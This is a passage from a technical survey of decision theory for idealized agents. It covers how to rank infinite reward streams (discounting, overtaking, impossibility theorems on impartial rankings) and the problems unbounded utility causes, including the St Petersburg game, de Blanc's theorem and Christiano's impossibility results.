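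*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) ranks policies that run forever by comparing their expected sums at each step. One policy is at least as good as another if, after some step, its expected sum so far is never lower. Which policy is ahead may change for a long time before that step. If it never stops changing, neither policy is at least as good as the other. The agent can therefore compare any two gambles over finite histories and still be unable to compare two policies.

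The rule also favours speed in cases where the original button preference does not. Suppose one agent presses with probability 1/2 each day and another with probability 1/4. Both will press eventually with probability 1, but the rule ranks the faster agent higher because it is more likely to have pressed by any given day, even though this lead shrinks towards zero.

### Discount schedules and changes of plan

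An agent that discounts may plan to do something later and then change its mind, even though it has learned nothing new. Lattimore and Hutter cite people who would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow. *Hyperbolic* discounting, in which a payoff d days away has weight 1/(1 + κd), produces this reversal. With κ = 0.2, the $110 is worth 15.3 and the $100 is worth 14.3 when they are 31 and 30 days away. Thirty days later, the $110 is worth 91.7 and the $100 is worth 100.

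To find out which schedules avoid such reversals, Lattimore and Hutter let the weights change as the agent ages. At each step k, the agent gives some weight to the reward at every later step. They prove that its plans stay consistent in every environment if and only if, at each k, these weights are a constant multiple of the ones it gave the same steps at the start. The constant may differ for each k.

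One direction is easy, since multiplying all the weights by a positive constant does not change which policy has the highest sum. For the other direction, suppose the ratio between the weights of two future steps changes as the agent ages. We can then build an environment where the agent must choose between a reward at one step and a reward at the other, and set the sizes of the rewards so that the agent prefers one under the old ratio and the other under the new ratio.

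If the weight depends only on the delay, the condition allows only geometric discounting, with weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on. Robert Strotz proved a version of this in 1955. If the weight may also depend on the agent's age, many other schedules are consistent. An agent can, for example, give step t the weight 1/(t(t + 1)) throughout its life. The weights from step k onwards add up to 1/k, so to cover 99 per cent of the remaining weight, the agent has to look ahead to about step 100 times k. At step 1 it has to look ahead to about step 100, and at step 1,000 to about step 100,000. Its plans never conflict, but its preferences aren't stationary in Koopmans's sense, because it becomes more patient as it ages.

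Inconsistency can greatly reduce the reward an agent receives. In another example by Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can claim a single reward at any step, and the reward is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on. An agent that only considers the current step and the next one always plans to claim the reward at the next step, and it makes the same plan again when that step arrives, so it never receives anything. A geometric discounter with γ = 0.9 plans to claim the reward at step 3 and does so. Small inconsistencies are less dangerous. Lattimore and Hutter bound the loss in terms of how much the weights change, so rounding errors in a geometric schedule can't cause a large loss.

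Consistency alone doesn't prevent endless postponement. An agent that gives every step the weight 1 satisfies the condition but has no best policy in the same example, as with the earlier reward of 1 − 1/t. Lattimore and Hutter exclude such cases by assuming that the expected value of the remaining steps shrinks to zero. This holds if the weights have a finite sum. Without discounting, the assumption restricts the environments in which the theory applies.

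### Totals, averages and overtaking

The simplest undiscounted criterion is the total of all payoffs. It can't rank a stream of 2s above a stream of 1s, even though the 2s are better every day, because both totals are infinite.

The long-run average gives the right answer in that case, but changing the payoffs on finitely many days never affects it, and even raising the payoff on every day can leave it unchanged. For example, adding 1/n to the payoff on day n does not change the average.

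An agent that maximises the average can therefore procrastinate. Suppose it may start work on any day and earns 1 a day from then on. Starting on day 1 or day one million gives an average of 1, while never starting gives 0. This is the button preference on another scale, so the agent can again put off the decision on any particular day.

The average may not exist. An example is the earlier history of alternating blocks that double in length, such as one day of 1, two days of 0, four days of 1, eight days of 0, and so on.

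The lower limit of the running average always exists, but it gives odd results for gambles. This stream and its mirror image, which has 0s and 1s exchanged, both have a lower limit of 1/3, so a coin toss between them has an expected utility of 1/3. The agent would therefore prefer a guaranteed 0.4 every day, even though the coin toss has an expected payoff of 0.5 each day.

Zame's *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (2007) lists three criteria for comparing streams without first giving each one a number. The *long-run average* criterion prefers x to y if the lower limit of x's average daily lead over y is positive. The *overtaking* criterion prefers x if its running total eventually stays ahead of y's by at least some fixed amount. The *patient limit* criterion prefers x if it has the higher discounted sum for every discount factor close enough to 1.

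Overtaking counts finite gains in reward. In the example with the start of work, an agent that starts a day earlier stays ahead by 1 forever, so it should start at once. Overtaking can also favor giving up reward now for more later. Suppose one stream gives no reward for 100 days and then 2 a day, while another always gives 1 a day. The delayed stream moves ahead after day 200 and its lead grows without limit, so overtaking ranks it higher. The patient limit does too, because the delayed stream has the higher discounted sum for every γ above about 0.993. An agent with γ = 0.99 would choose the steady stream.

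But overtaking leaves many pairs unranked. For the doubling blocks and their mirror image, the lead at the ends of successive blocks is 1, −1, 3, −5, 11 and so on, so neither stream stays ahead permanently. The other two criteria don't rank this pair either, because the average lead also keeps changing sign, and the stream with the larger discounted sum changes infinitely often as γ approaches 1.

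The criteria can also give different results. The running total of the stream 1 0 1 0 … is 1 higher than that of 0 1 0 1 … after every odd day and equal to it after every even day. The patient limit and the rule that Bowling and colleagues use for policies both rank the stream that starts with 1 higher. Zame's version of overtaking leaves the pair unranked because the difference between the totals keeps returning to zero.

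### What impartiality rules out

Economists have studied whether a better criterion could fill these gaps while still treating all days alike, though they consider generations instead of days. They usually require two conditions. *Finite anonymity*, or impartiality, means that rearranging the payoffs of finitely many days makes a stream neither better nor worse. The *Pareto* condition, in its strong form, means that one stream is better than another if it pays more on at least one day and less on none.

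The rearrangements have to be finite. The streams 1 0 1 0 1 0 … and 0 0 1 0 1 0 … both contain infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, so an infinite rearrangement turns one into the other. Treating them as equally good would violate the Pareto condition, which requires the first to be better.

Prefix continuity contradicts impartiality and the Pareto condition. Moving one good day from day 1 to day n is a finite rearrangement, so by impartiality it does not change the value of the stream. As n grows, these equally good streams converge on b b b …, which is worse by the Pareto condition. Peter Diamond proved a stronger result in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (1965). As Zame states it, no complete and transitive ranking satisfies impartiality, the Pareto condition and continuity, even if continuity applies only to streams that are close on every day at once.

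In *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with Intergenerational Equity* (2003), Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra then proved that no real-valued utility function, continuous or not, satisfies both impartiality and the Pareto condition.

A proof of this needs only payoffs of 0 and 1. Number all the fractions between 0 and 1 as q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the stream that has a 1 on day n exactly when qₙ is less than r. Let z(r) be the same stream with one of its 0s changed to a 1. If a utility function W satisfies the Pareto condition, W(z(r)) is greater than W(x(r)), so there is an interval between the two values.

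For any larger number s, the stream x(s) has all the 1s of x(r) and infinitely many more. By impartiality, we can move the extra 1 in z(r) to a day when x(s) has a 1 and x(r) does not, without changing the utility of z(r). The rearranged stream is still lower than x(s) on infinitely many days and higher on none, so W(z(r)) is less than W(x(s)). The interval for r therefore lies below the interval for s. This gives a separate interval for every real number between 0 and 1. Each interval contains a fraction, but there are too few fractions for each of these real numbers to have a different one.

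Similarly, *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero, 2007) shows that no real-valued function preserves all the comparisons made by overtaking. Extending overtaking to the streams it leaves unranked can therefore produce at most a ranking, not a utility function in the ordinary sense.

### A complete ranking that nobody can write down

Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in *Equity among Generations* (1980) that such a complete ranking exists, starting from an explicit partial ranking. A stream x is better than y in this partial ranking if some finite rearrangement of x is higher than y on at least one day and lower on none. No stream is better than itself, because a finite rearrangement leaves the total over the affected days unchanged. This ranking is impartial and satisfies the Pareto condition, but it leaves most trade-offs unranked, such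 as a single payoff of 1 against two payoffs of 0.6.

Svensson completed it using Edward Szpilrajn's theorem that any partial ranking can be extended to a complete one. If we could put all pairs of streams in a numbered list, we could take the unranked pairs in turn, rank each as we like, and add whatever follows by transitivity. But there are too many pairs for any such list, so the theorem relies on the *axiom of choice*. Under this axiom, we can select one member from each set in any collection of non-empty sets, even without a rule for selecting them.

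*Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set* (Lauwers, 2009) describes another construction, which extends the overtaking idea so that any two streams can be compared. It uses an ultrafilter, which classifies every set of days as "large" or not. Any set that omits only finitely many days is large. For every set, either it or its complement is large, but not both. The overlap of two large sets is also large. One stream is at least as good as another if the days on which its running total is at least as high form a large set.

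This ranks every pair, including the doubling blocks and their mirror image, but nothing in those two streams determines which ranks higher, and a different ultrafilter could reverse the result. Lauwers notes that some impatience also remains. The stream 1 0 0 0 … ranks above 1/2 1/4 1/8 …, although both sum to 1, because the running total of the second stream never reaches 1.

Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel conjectured in 2003 that nobody could describe a complete ranking of this kind explicitly. Zame confirmed this by showing that the set of ranked pairs in such a ranking cannot be *measurable*. This means the usual theory of probability cannot assign a probability to one randomly chosen stream being at least as good as another.

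His argument is simplest when all payoffs are 0 or 1 and a fair coin determines each one. Suppose the ranking is measurable, and hold x fixed. Rearranging finitely many days of y does not change whether y is better than x, and by a theorem of Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage, such an event has probability 0 or 1. Applying the theorem again to x shows that y is better than x with overall probability 0 or 1. By symmetry, x is better than y with the same probability. These probabilities cannot both be 1, so both are 0, and a random pair is tied with probability 1.

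Therefore, some stream x ties with almost every y. Changing the first payoff of y from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0 gives a stream that is just as random as y, so it also ties with x with probability 1. Then y ties with its altered copy, but by the Pareto condition the one that starts with 1 is better.

Zame also stated a theorem that every impartial ranking leaves almost all pairs of streams without a strict preference. In *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, a correction to Zame's paper, Greinecker and Nielsen show that this is false. They modify Svensson's construction so that two streams tie only when one is a finite rearrangement of the other, which has probability zero for a random pair. The mistake does not affect Zame's other results, because elsewhere he uses the faulty step only after assuming measurability.

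Robert Solovay showed in 1970 that set theory is consistent with every set of real numbers being measurable if the axiom of choice is replaced with a weaker axiom that still suffices for ordinary calculus. In that version of set theory, no complete ranking with the required properties exists, so any proof that one exists must use more than the weaker axiom. Zame also proves that even with the full axiom of choice, no formula can be proved to define a ranking with these properties. Some formula might still define one. In Kurt Gödel's constructible universe, a special model of set theory, some formula does, but the standard axioms do not prove that every set belongs to that model.

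Lauwers reaches a similar conclusion with a different proof. For each infinite set of days n₁, n₂, n₃ and so on, he compares two streams. The first has 1s from n₁ until just before n₂, from n₃ until just before n₄, and so on, while the second has 1s in the gaps. He puts the set into a class if the second stream is better. Dropping or merging a few days can reverse the comparison, and he shows that every infinite set of days contains infinite subsets both inside and outside the class. Mathematicians call such a class *non-Ramsey*, and its existence also requires some form of the axiom of choice.

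The evidence does not depend on Solovay's model alone. That model requires an extra assumption about very large infinite sets, which might in principle be inconsistent. Greinecker and Nielsen explain that Dubey and Laguzzi (2019), in *Social welfare relations and irregular sets*, derive another kind of irregular set from an impartial Paretian ranking, and that Saharon Shelah had already shown that this kind can be excluded without the extra assumption.

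### Whether such a ranking is a utility

Hermann Weyl compared a proof of this kind to learning that a treasure exists but not where it is. Lauwers adds that in this case nobody will ever reveal the location. The button preference is different because one sentence describes it completely, even though no program can evaluate it.

The ranking would also remain uncomputable with an oracle for halting questions. If a program could read two streams and revise its guess until it settled on the better one, the resulting ranking would be measurable. Zame's theorem therefore rules out limit-computable rankings, even if the program may consult oracles while it reads.

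The ranking also can't guide choices between gambles in the usual way, because there are no numbers to average. But the ultrafilter construction extends to gambles if we compare expected running totals. It then satisfies the ordering and independence axioms but not the Archimedean one. For example, any positive chance of a payoff of 1 every day beats a guaranteed single payoff of 1, because its expected running total eventually exceeds 1.

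On the representational reading, an agent might have such preferences without containing any description of them, but an observer could never say which ranking the agent has. For any pair x and y that Svensson's partial ranking leaves open, one complete extension puts x above y and another puts y above x. All the extensions agree only on the comparisons in the partial ranking, which we could already write down, so any comparisons added to complete it are arbitrary. Svensson's theorem is valuable as a proof that the conditions are consistent, but it doesn't supply a utility function that anyone could use.

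The obstacle is smaller for an agent that only has to compare streams that programs can generate. There are countably many such streams, so we can number the pairs and decide them in order. When the conditions and our earlier decisions leave a pair open, we prefer the stream of the lower-numbered program. This rule defines a complete, impartial and Paretian ranking without the axiom of choice, and because there are only countably many streams, a real-valued utility function represents it. If the payoffs and environment are computable, every computable policy produces a computable stream of expected payoffs, so the rule could also rank policies. But no program could carry out the rule in general, and the ranking would depend on how we numbered the programs.

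### Discounting or an incomplete ranking

Discounting has strong practical advantages. A discounted sum of bounded rewards is finite, a program can approximate it from a finite prefix of the rewards, and geometric weights keep the agent's plans consistent over time. Lattimore and Hutter also justify discounting without assuming impatience. If an agent dies with probability 1 − γ at each step and doesn't care what happens afterwards, its expected undiscounted total reward is a geometrically discounted sum.

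This justification supports only as much discounting as the risk of death warrants. Suppose an agent's chance of surviving each step is either 0.9 or 0.999, and it considers both equally likely. The weights it should give to future steps fall by about 5 per cent per step at first, but by only about 0.1 per cent per step after step 100. These weights are not geometric, yet they satisfy Lattimore and Hutter's condition for consistent plans, because an agent that survives raises its probability for the safer world by Bayes' rule. If there is any positive probability that the future is endless, with a payoff of 1 at every step, the expected total is infinite despite the risk of death.

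Lattimore and Hutter also mention the opposite view, that an explicit discount is unnecessary because the environment can already represent both the risks of delay and any preference for early rewards. This approach separates facts from values more cleanly, but it works only in environments where expected rewards fall off quickly enough.

The ethical objection is to any discount that remains after allowing for risk. Henry Sidgwick wrote that "the time at which a man exists cannot affect the value of his happiness". Frank Ramsey, who built one of the first economic models with an infinite horizon, thought that discounting later enjoyments "arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". At a rate of 1 per cent a year, one life today counts as much as about 23,000 lives a thousand years from now. Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal showed in 1974 that when an economy depends on an exhaustible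 resource, any positive discount rate can make it optimal to let the welfare of distant generations decline, even when a sustainable path exists.

This objection is strongest when the days of a stream stand for different people. An agent that prefers its own rewards sooner treats nobody unfairly. Discounting less steeply weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because for any fixed γ below 1 there is some delay after which a very large benefit counts for less than a trivial one today.

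Anyone who rejects discounting on these grounds, and wants every improvement to count, cannot use a utility function over all streams. The natural alternative is an incomplete ranking such as overtaking. It is impartial, satisfies the Pareto condition when finitely many days differ, and can be stated in a line. It also leaves two streams unranked when we have no reason to rank them either way.

This means giving up completeness, an axiom that most formal work on agents takes for granted. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis rules out goals with incomparable outcomes. Bowling and colleagues distinguish having no preference between two outcomes from being indifferent between them, and they cite Ruth Chang's discussion of whether virtues such as justice and mercy are comparable. Robert Aumann developed a version of utility theory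 without completeness in 1962.

In simple environments, the gaps may matter little. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that in any Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, some policy is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. An agent that uses the patient limit therefore has a best policy in these environments, even though the criterion does not rank every pair of streams. The threshold for "close enough" depends on the environment, so an agent that doesn't know its environment cannot simply pick a safe discount factor in advance.

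An agent with gaps in its preferences needs a rule for choosing between unranked streams. Suppose it has the stream of doubling blocks and is offered the mirror image in exchange. It may accept, since the two are unranked. It may then exchange the mirror image for the original stream with 0.01 deducted from every payoff, since those two are also unranked. It now has a stream strictly worse than the one it started with. The agent can avoid this by refusing any stream worse than one it has given up, but then its choices depend on past offers as well as on the streams themselves.

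## Unbounded utility and expectations that do not exist

Endless streams of payoffs can produce infinite totals, but expected utility can also be infinite when every outcome has finite utility. This happens in the *St Petersburg game*, the earlier example in which an agent tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and gets 2ⁿ if that happens on toss n. Nicolaus Bernoulli described an early version with a die in 1713, and the game is named after the St Petersburg journal in which his cousin Daniel discussed it in 1738.

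### Infinite and undefined expectations

Each value of n adds 1 to the game's expected payoff, so it is infinite, but the player has only a one in four chance of winning more than 4.

In 1728 Gabriel Cramér replied that money becomes less useful the more of it one has. In his version the prizes are 1, 2, 4 coins and so on. If the utility of a prize is the square root of the number of coins, the game has an expected utility of about 1.7, the same as a guaranteed 2.9 coins. But the expected utility is infinite again if we raise the prizes until the n-th has utility 2ⁿ, so modern versions state the prizes in utility from the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* discusses the objection that nobody could provide such prizes. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson point out that the offer's expected utility is still infinite if an agent thinks there is even a one-in-a-billion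 chance that it is genuine.

An expectation can be undefined rather than infinite. Suppose the player wins 2ⁿ if n is odd and loses 2ⁿ if n is even. The gains alone add up to infinity and the losses to minus infinity, so the expectation is undefined. In the Pasadena game, which Harris Nover and Hájek introduced in 2004, the player wins 2ⁿ/n for odd n and loses 2ⁿ/n for even n. The contributions to the expectation are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on, which sum to about 0.69 in that order. If we reorder them so that two losses follow each gain, they sum to about 0.35. An expected utility has a definite finite value only if the sum still converges when we ignore the minus signs.

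### De Blanc's theorem

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) proves, under three assumptions, that the universal prior already contains hypotheses with the same effect as such a game. An agent therefore faces the problem even if it never meets one.

The first concerns the agent's hypotheses about its environment, which his model represents as a function that determines the next observation from the agent's actions so far. The agent must assign positive probability to every computable function of this kind, and it may consider others too.

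The second requires that some program can read the code of any computable environment and output a positive lower bound on the environment's prior probability. For the universal prior, the program can output 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the length of the code in bits, because the shortest code for that environment has at most L bits.

The third concerns utility, which is a function of the infinite sequence of observations. The function doesn't have to be computable, but a program must be able to examine finite prefixes and, for some of them, output a number no greater than the utility of any continuation. These guaranteed minimums must have no upper limit. De Blanc calls such a utility function *computably unbounded from above*.

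The theorem is that if all this holds for the histories that are still possible, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If the utility function is also computably unbounded from below, the expectation is always undefined. The agent then can't use expected utility to choose between policies.

An earlier paper, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), analyzes a single exchange in which the agent sends the environment a number and gets a number back. In this setting, a computable utility function has finite expectations if and only if it is bounded.

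### The proof

For example, the universal prior includes, for any n, an environment that searches for a history with utility at least 2ⁿ and then prints it. Its program has a fixed part that does the searching and a part that specifies n. For n = 1,000, the second part takes about 20 bits, which divides the weight by about a million, while the utility is at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰. As n grows, the utility increases much faster than the weight decreases.

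De Blanc's proof works for any prior with a computable lower bound.

1. Given a target m, a program can find a prefix that guarantees a utility of at least m. The program that supplies the minimums may never halt on some prefixes, so the search runs it on all of them in parallel, a few steps at a time. Since the minimums have no upper limit, the search always succeeds.

2. Number all programs that might output a whole number. For each program k, construct an environment Eₖ that first reproduces everything the agent has observed so far. It then runs program k, takes the output as its target m, finds a continuation worth at least m and prints it. After that it repeats one fixed observation forever. It ignores the agent's actions, so the utility is the same under every policy.

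3. A program can construct the code of Eₖ from k and compute a lower bound on its probability. Let r(j) be the largest reciprocal of these bounds for k = 1 to j. Then r is computable, and each of these environments for which program k halts has probability at least 1/r(j).

4. Let B(j) be the largest number that any of the first j programs outputs before halting. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. If it didn't, some computable function f would be at least as large as B everywhere, after we add a constant to cover the early exceptions. By Kleene's recursion theorem, we can write a program that knows its own number p and outputs f(p) + 1. But B(p) would then be at least f(p) + 1, which is a contradiction.

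5. So B(j) is greater than r(j) for infinitely many j. For each such j, one of the environments has utility at least B(j) and probability at least 1/r(j), so it adds more than 1 to the expected utility. Because B(j) grows without limit, infinitely many different environments do this, and the sum can't converge.

Learning doesn't help, because all of these environments assign probability 1 to the observations so far, and Bayes' rule therefore never lowers their probabilities. Evidence eliminates some dangerous hypotheses, but others consistent with it always remain.

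### Caring about more than observations

De Blanc describes the assumption that utility depends only on observations as perhaps the most "philosophically questionable" in his paper. He compares it to assuming that people care about their perceptions of family and friends instead of about the family and friends themselves.

The proof uses this assumption when Eₖ creates utility by printing a history. That may be impossible if utility depends on the agent's actions. For example, let the utility be the number of days before the agent first presses a button, or 0 if it never does. This function is unbounded, but an agent that always presses on day 5 gets 4 in every environment, so its expected utility is 4 under any prior.

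But caring about the outside world doesn't generally avoid the problem. Suppose utility is the number of happy people who ever live, whether or not the agent observes them. The agent's hypotheses must then describe people as well as observations, and a short program can describe a world with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ happy people. De Blanc's proof still works if a program can find worlds of ever higher utility and a lower bound on the probability of each. He suggests the argument may extend to other kinds of utility function.

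### Finite alphabets

De Blanc's theorem doesn't require an infinite set of possible observations. When the set is finite, compactness makes every computable utility function bounded, but the theorem requires only a computable lower bound, so it can still apply to utility functions that are not computable.

For example, let the utility of a binary history be the number of 1s before the first 0, and give the history of endless 1s utility 0. A program can output n when it reads a 0 after n 1s, and output nothing before then. Its outputs are guaranteed minimums with no upper limit, so the theorem applies. The function is not computable, because it is discontinuous at the history of endless 1s. Wyeth and Hutter avoid such cases by requiring continuity.

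Whether the expectation is finite depends on the prior. If a fair coin determines each symbol, the expected number of 1s before the first 0 is 1. Under the universal prior it is infinite, because some enormous numbers have short descriptions. A program that prints 2¹⁰⁰⁰ 1s and then a 0 needs about 20 bits to specify the exponent, so it contributes about 2⁹⁸⁰ times a constant to the expectation.

The theorem does not cover unbounded utility functions that have no computable lower bound of this kind. De Blanc's example is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the observations, the length of the shortest program that generates them. He says that its expected value is finite, which is correct for the prior he uses as an illustration, in which the i-th program has weight proportional to 2⁻ⁱ, but not for the universal prior. Consider the environments that print n 1s followed by endless 0s, where n has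 k bits. A program can specify k in about 2 log₂ k bits and n in another k bits, so for each k these environments have a combined weight of at least c/k² for some constant c. Most have a complexity of about k or more, so each k adds at least roughly c/k to the expected value, and the sum of these terms over all k is infinite. A function that grows slowly enough with complexity does have a finite expectation, but it has no unbounded computable lower bound. It is hard to think of a goal that would have this form.

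### Impossibility without a utility function

The trouble could come from the attempt to calculate an infinite sum. Paul Christiano's *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022) shows that it also affects preferences between gambles, even if nobody calculates anything. He assumes that the agent has preferences over all probability distributions on outcomes, including those with infinitely many outcomes. The preferences don't have to be complete or transitive. His first result concerns three conditions:

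- *Antisymmetry*: the agent never prefers A to B and also B to A.
- *Unbounded utilities*: there is a baseline outcome and an infinite series of others, each more than twice as good as the one before. This means that the agent prefers a half chance of the next outcome, and otherwise the baseline, to the current outcome for certain. It also prefers a half chance of the first outcome to the baseline.
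- *Dominance*: if every component of one mixture is worse than the corresponding component of another, and the probabilities are the same, then the first mixture is worse. This applies to infinite mixtures too.

No preferences satisfy all three. Call the baseline X₀ and the other outcomes X₁, X₂, X₄, X₈ and so on, and consider this gamble:

½X₀ + ¼X₁ + ⅛X₂ + 1/16 X₄ + …

If we divide the baseline's probability among the other outcomes, we can write the same gamble as

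½(½X₀ + ½X₁) + ¼(½X₀ + ½X₂) + ⅛(½X₀ + ½X₄) + …

The second condition implies that the agent prefers each bracket to the corresponding outcome in the first expression so, by dominance, the gamble is worse than itself, which contradicts antisymmetry.

The proof rearranges only sums of probabilities, which converge. Both expressions give every outcome the same probability, and no step adds up utilities. The proof therefore avoids a commenter's objection that one can't safely rearrange an infinite series that doesn't converge.

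A stronger result uses both good and bad outcomes. Suppose a gamble has outcomes worth 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. (The proof needs only the preferences that these numbers illustrate.) If we pair the first outcome with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, each pair is worse than 0 on average. If we leave the first outcome alone and pair the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on, every group is better than 0 on average. Christiano's *weak dominance* requires a mixture to be better than an outcome if every component is better than that outcome, and worse if every component is worse. The gamble would therefore have to be both better and worse than 0.

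He later became more willing to give up dominance, so he added a version with values 1, −2, 4, −8 and so on, in which each pair balances exactly. This version replaces dominance with the condition that a mixture of gambles, each exactly as good as an outcome X, is also exactly as good as X. One grouping makes the whole gamble as good as 0, but the other leaves the first outcome unpaired, which makes the gamble better than 0, given transitivity and the assumption that a mixture of two gambles lies between them in value.

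### Two St Petersburg tickets

Violating such principles also affects what an agent does. *Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs, 2020) shows this with a character called Lin, who values money linearly and always prefers a gamble that is certain to do at least as well as another and may do better.

To Lin, the St Petersburg game is worth more than any finite sum, because a version that stops after n tosses is worth n. But if she had something better than every finite sum, such as true love, she wouldn't trade it for the game, which always pays a finite amount. So no outcome has exactly the same value as the game, and adding infinite numbers to the utility scale doesn't change this.

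Lin has a ticket for one such game, A. Someone across town offers her $100 and a ticket for a separate game, B, in exchange for it. The trip costs only $50, so she goes. On arrival she learns that B has paid $16. A is still undecided and is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she refuses the swap. She would have refused whatever B had paid, so she always ends up with A minus $50, when she could have stayed at home and kept A. In a variant, Lin foresees a similar change of mind and pays $50 to avoid learning the result of a game.

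Lin's preferences violate what Russell and Isaacs call the *Countable Sure Thing Principle*. The principle applies when the possibilities are divided into a finite or infinite list of cases, each with positive probability. If an agent prefers one option to another in every case, it must also prefer that option overall. Lin prefers B given any result of A, and prefers A given any result of B, so the principle would require her to prefer each option to the other overall, which is impossible.

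The version for finitely many cases is a central part of Leonard Savage's theory of expected utility. Two standard reasons for accepting it are that it prevents foreseeable losses and that it ensures free information is never harmful. Russell and Isaacs argue that these reasons support the infinite version equally well. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) reply that an agent who can't control its future self may suffer a loss without being irrational. Russell and Isaacs answer that this defense would also excuse violations in finite cases, so it gives no reason to treat infinite cases differently.

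### Bounding utility

De Blanc suggests that the simplest solution may be to use a bounded utility function. Its expected value always exists, including under the universal prior, so the theorem doesn't affect the button preference.

Discounting alone does not guarantee bounded utility. A discounted sum is bounded if the daily rewards share a bound, but if the first day's reward can be any whole number, the sum is unbounded and the theorem still applies. The limit on daily rewards can sometimes rise over time without making the sum unbounded. If the reward on day t can't exceed 2ᵗ, a discount factor of 0.4 keeps the total bounded, because the largest possible discounted reward shrinks as 0.8ᵗ.

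The drawback of bounding utility concerns choices between small risks and very large prizes. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas consider an agent that can repeatedly exchange its prospects for a slightly lower probability of a far better prize. If each exchange multiplies the probability by 0.999, an agent that begins with a certain prize has less than a one in a thousand chance of winning after 6,905 exchanges. If every exchange is an improvement and preferences are transitive, the agent must prefer that small chance to the original certainty. Beckstead and Thomas call such an agent *reckless*. They call an agent *timid* if at some point it would refuse the exchange no matter how large the next prize was.

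A bound on utility makes an agent timid. Suppose utility lies between 0 and 1, and the agent is certain to get an outcome worth 0.9995. It would reject any gamble with a 0.1 per cent risk of getting 0, however large the prize, because the gamble's expected utility is at most 0.999.

Vann McGee finds bounded utility implausible over long periods. If utility is bounded and a chocolate bar today always adds the same amount, there must be some future date after which a thousand years of happiness is worth less than the chocolate bar. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne give a similar example, in which Methuselah prefers any positive chance of extra life, however small, to a guaranteed $1, provided the extra life is long enough. His preferences seem coherent, but no bounded utility function can represent them. Russell and Isaacs also find such preferences reasonable, and admit that they are "not sure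 what to think".

Robert Aumann argued against unbounded utility because it implies that, however poor the odds, there is a prize for which the agent would stake a long and happy life. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* replies that a long and happy life could have infinite utility, and might even be the best possible outcome. This removes Aumann's example, but if lesser prizes have unbounded finite utilities, they can still form a St Petersburg game.

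### Penalising large payoffs

Utility can stay unbounded if hypotheses with large payoffs are sufficiently improbable. One way to ensure this is to divide each hypothesis's weight in the universal prior by 1 + M, where M is the largest absolute utility that any policy could obtain if the hypothesis were true. We exclude hypotheses with no finite M. Each remaining hypothesis contributes less than its original weight to the expected utility, so the sum converges. It still converges after any observation of positive probability, because Bayes' rule can increase the weights by at most a limited factor.

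De Blanc's theorem does not apply to this prior because no program can compute a positive lower bound for all its weights. Some short programs lead to utilities larger than any computable function of their length, so the penalties must grow just as fast. The agent therefore gives up the universal prior, in which any hypothesis with a short program gets a substantial weight. The agent can still come to believe in a world where M is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, but it needs about 1,000 extra bits of evidence, as much as a hypothesis gains by correctly predicting 1,000 tosses of a fair coin.

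Penalizing long computations does not guarantee a finite expected utility. A program needs at least n steps to print n 1s, so dividing its weight by the number of steps makes the expected number of 1s before the first 0 finite. But if n 1s are worth 4ⁿ instead of n, the expected utility is infinite again.

Penalties based on utility also make an agent's beliefs depend on its values. Two agents with the same evidence would disagree about how many people exist because one of them cares about the number. In the discussion of Christiano's post, one commenter hoped that a better theory of how observers locate themselves in the universe would justify low probabilities for enormous gambles, but didn't claim to have one. A reply distinguished the probability that one person's decision affects an enormous number of people from the probability that so many people exist. There may be good reasons to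 think the first is small, but they don't apply to the second. A utility function over whole worlds depends on both.

### Comparing differences

Two options can both have infinite expected utility and still differ by a finite amount. If we add $1 to every prize of a St Petersburg ticket, the new ticket always pays $1 more than the old one. Mark Colyvan's *relative expectation theory* (2008) subtracts one option's utility from the other's in each possible state of the world and then averages the differences. Here the average is 1, so the new ticket is better.

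This method conflicts with the common assumption that only the probabilities of the outcomes matter. Let A be the payoff of a St Petersburg ticket. Tickets B and C depend on A and one more coin toss. B pays 2 on heads and 2A on tails, while C pays 2A on heads and 2 on tails. Both have the same probabilities as A, namely a half chance of 2, a quarter chance of 4, and so on. Together, B and C always pay 2A + 2. If B and C were each exactly as good as A, the differences B − A and C − A would each be worth 0, but they always add up to 2.

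Russell and Isaacs cite a theorem of this kind by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, who also show that avoiding sure losses doesn't determine the value of an unbounded payoff. Suppose a payoff equals the number of fair coin tosses needed to get a head, so its expected value is 2. An agent can value this payoff at 3 while valuing bounded payoffs coherently, and no set of bets guarantees the agent a loss.

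The expected difference in utility between two policies is also undefined if they disagree about the next action. The environments in de Blanc's theorem ignore the agent's actions, so they cancel out of the difference. But the universal prior also contains environments that produce a very valuable history if the next action is a and a fixed ordinary history if it is b, and others that do the reverse. By the same argument as before, infinitely many environments of the first kind each add at least 1 to the expected difference between a and b, and infinitely many of the second kind each subtract at least 1.

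### Giving up an axiom

Christiano's proofs fail if the agent only has to rank gambles with finitely many outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms among those that imply bounded utility, but these axioms imply it only if the agent must also rank infinite gambles. Lin's linear utility for money satisfies the axioms when all gambles are finite. The post *Utility need not be bounded* reports a revision of Savage's axioms that allows both unbounded utility and the better-behaved infinite games.

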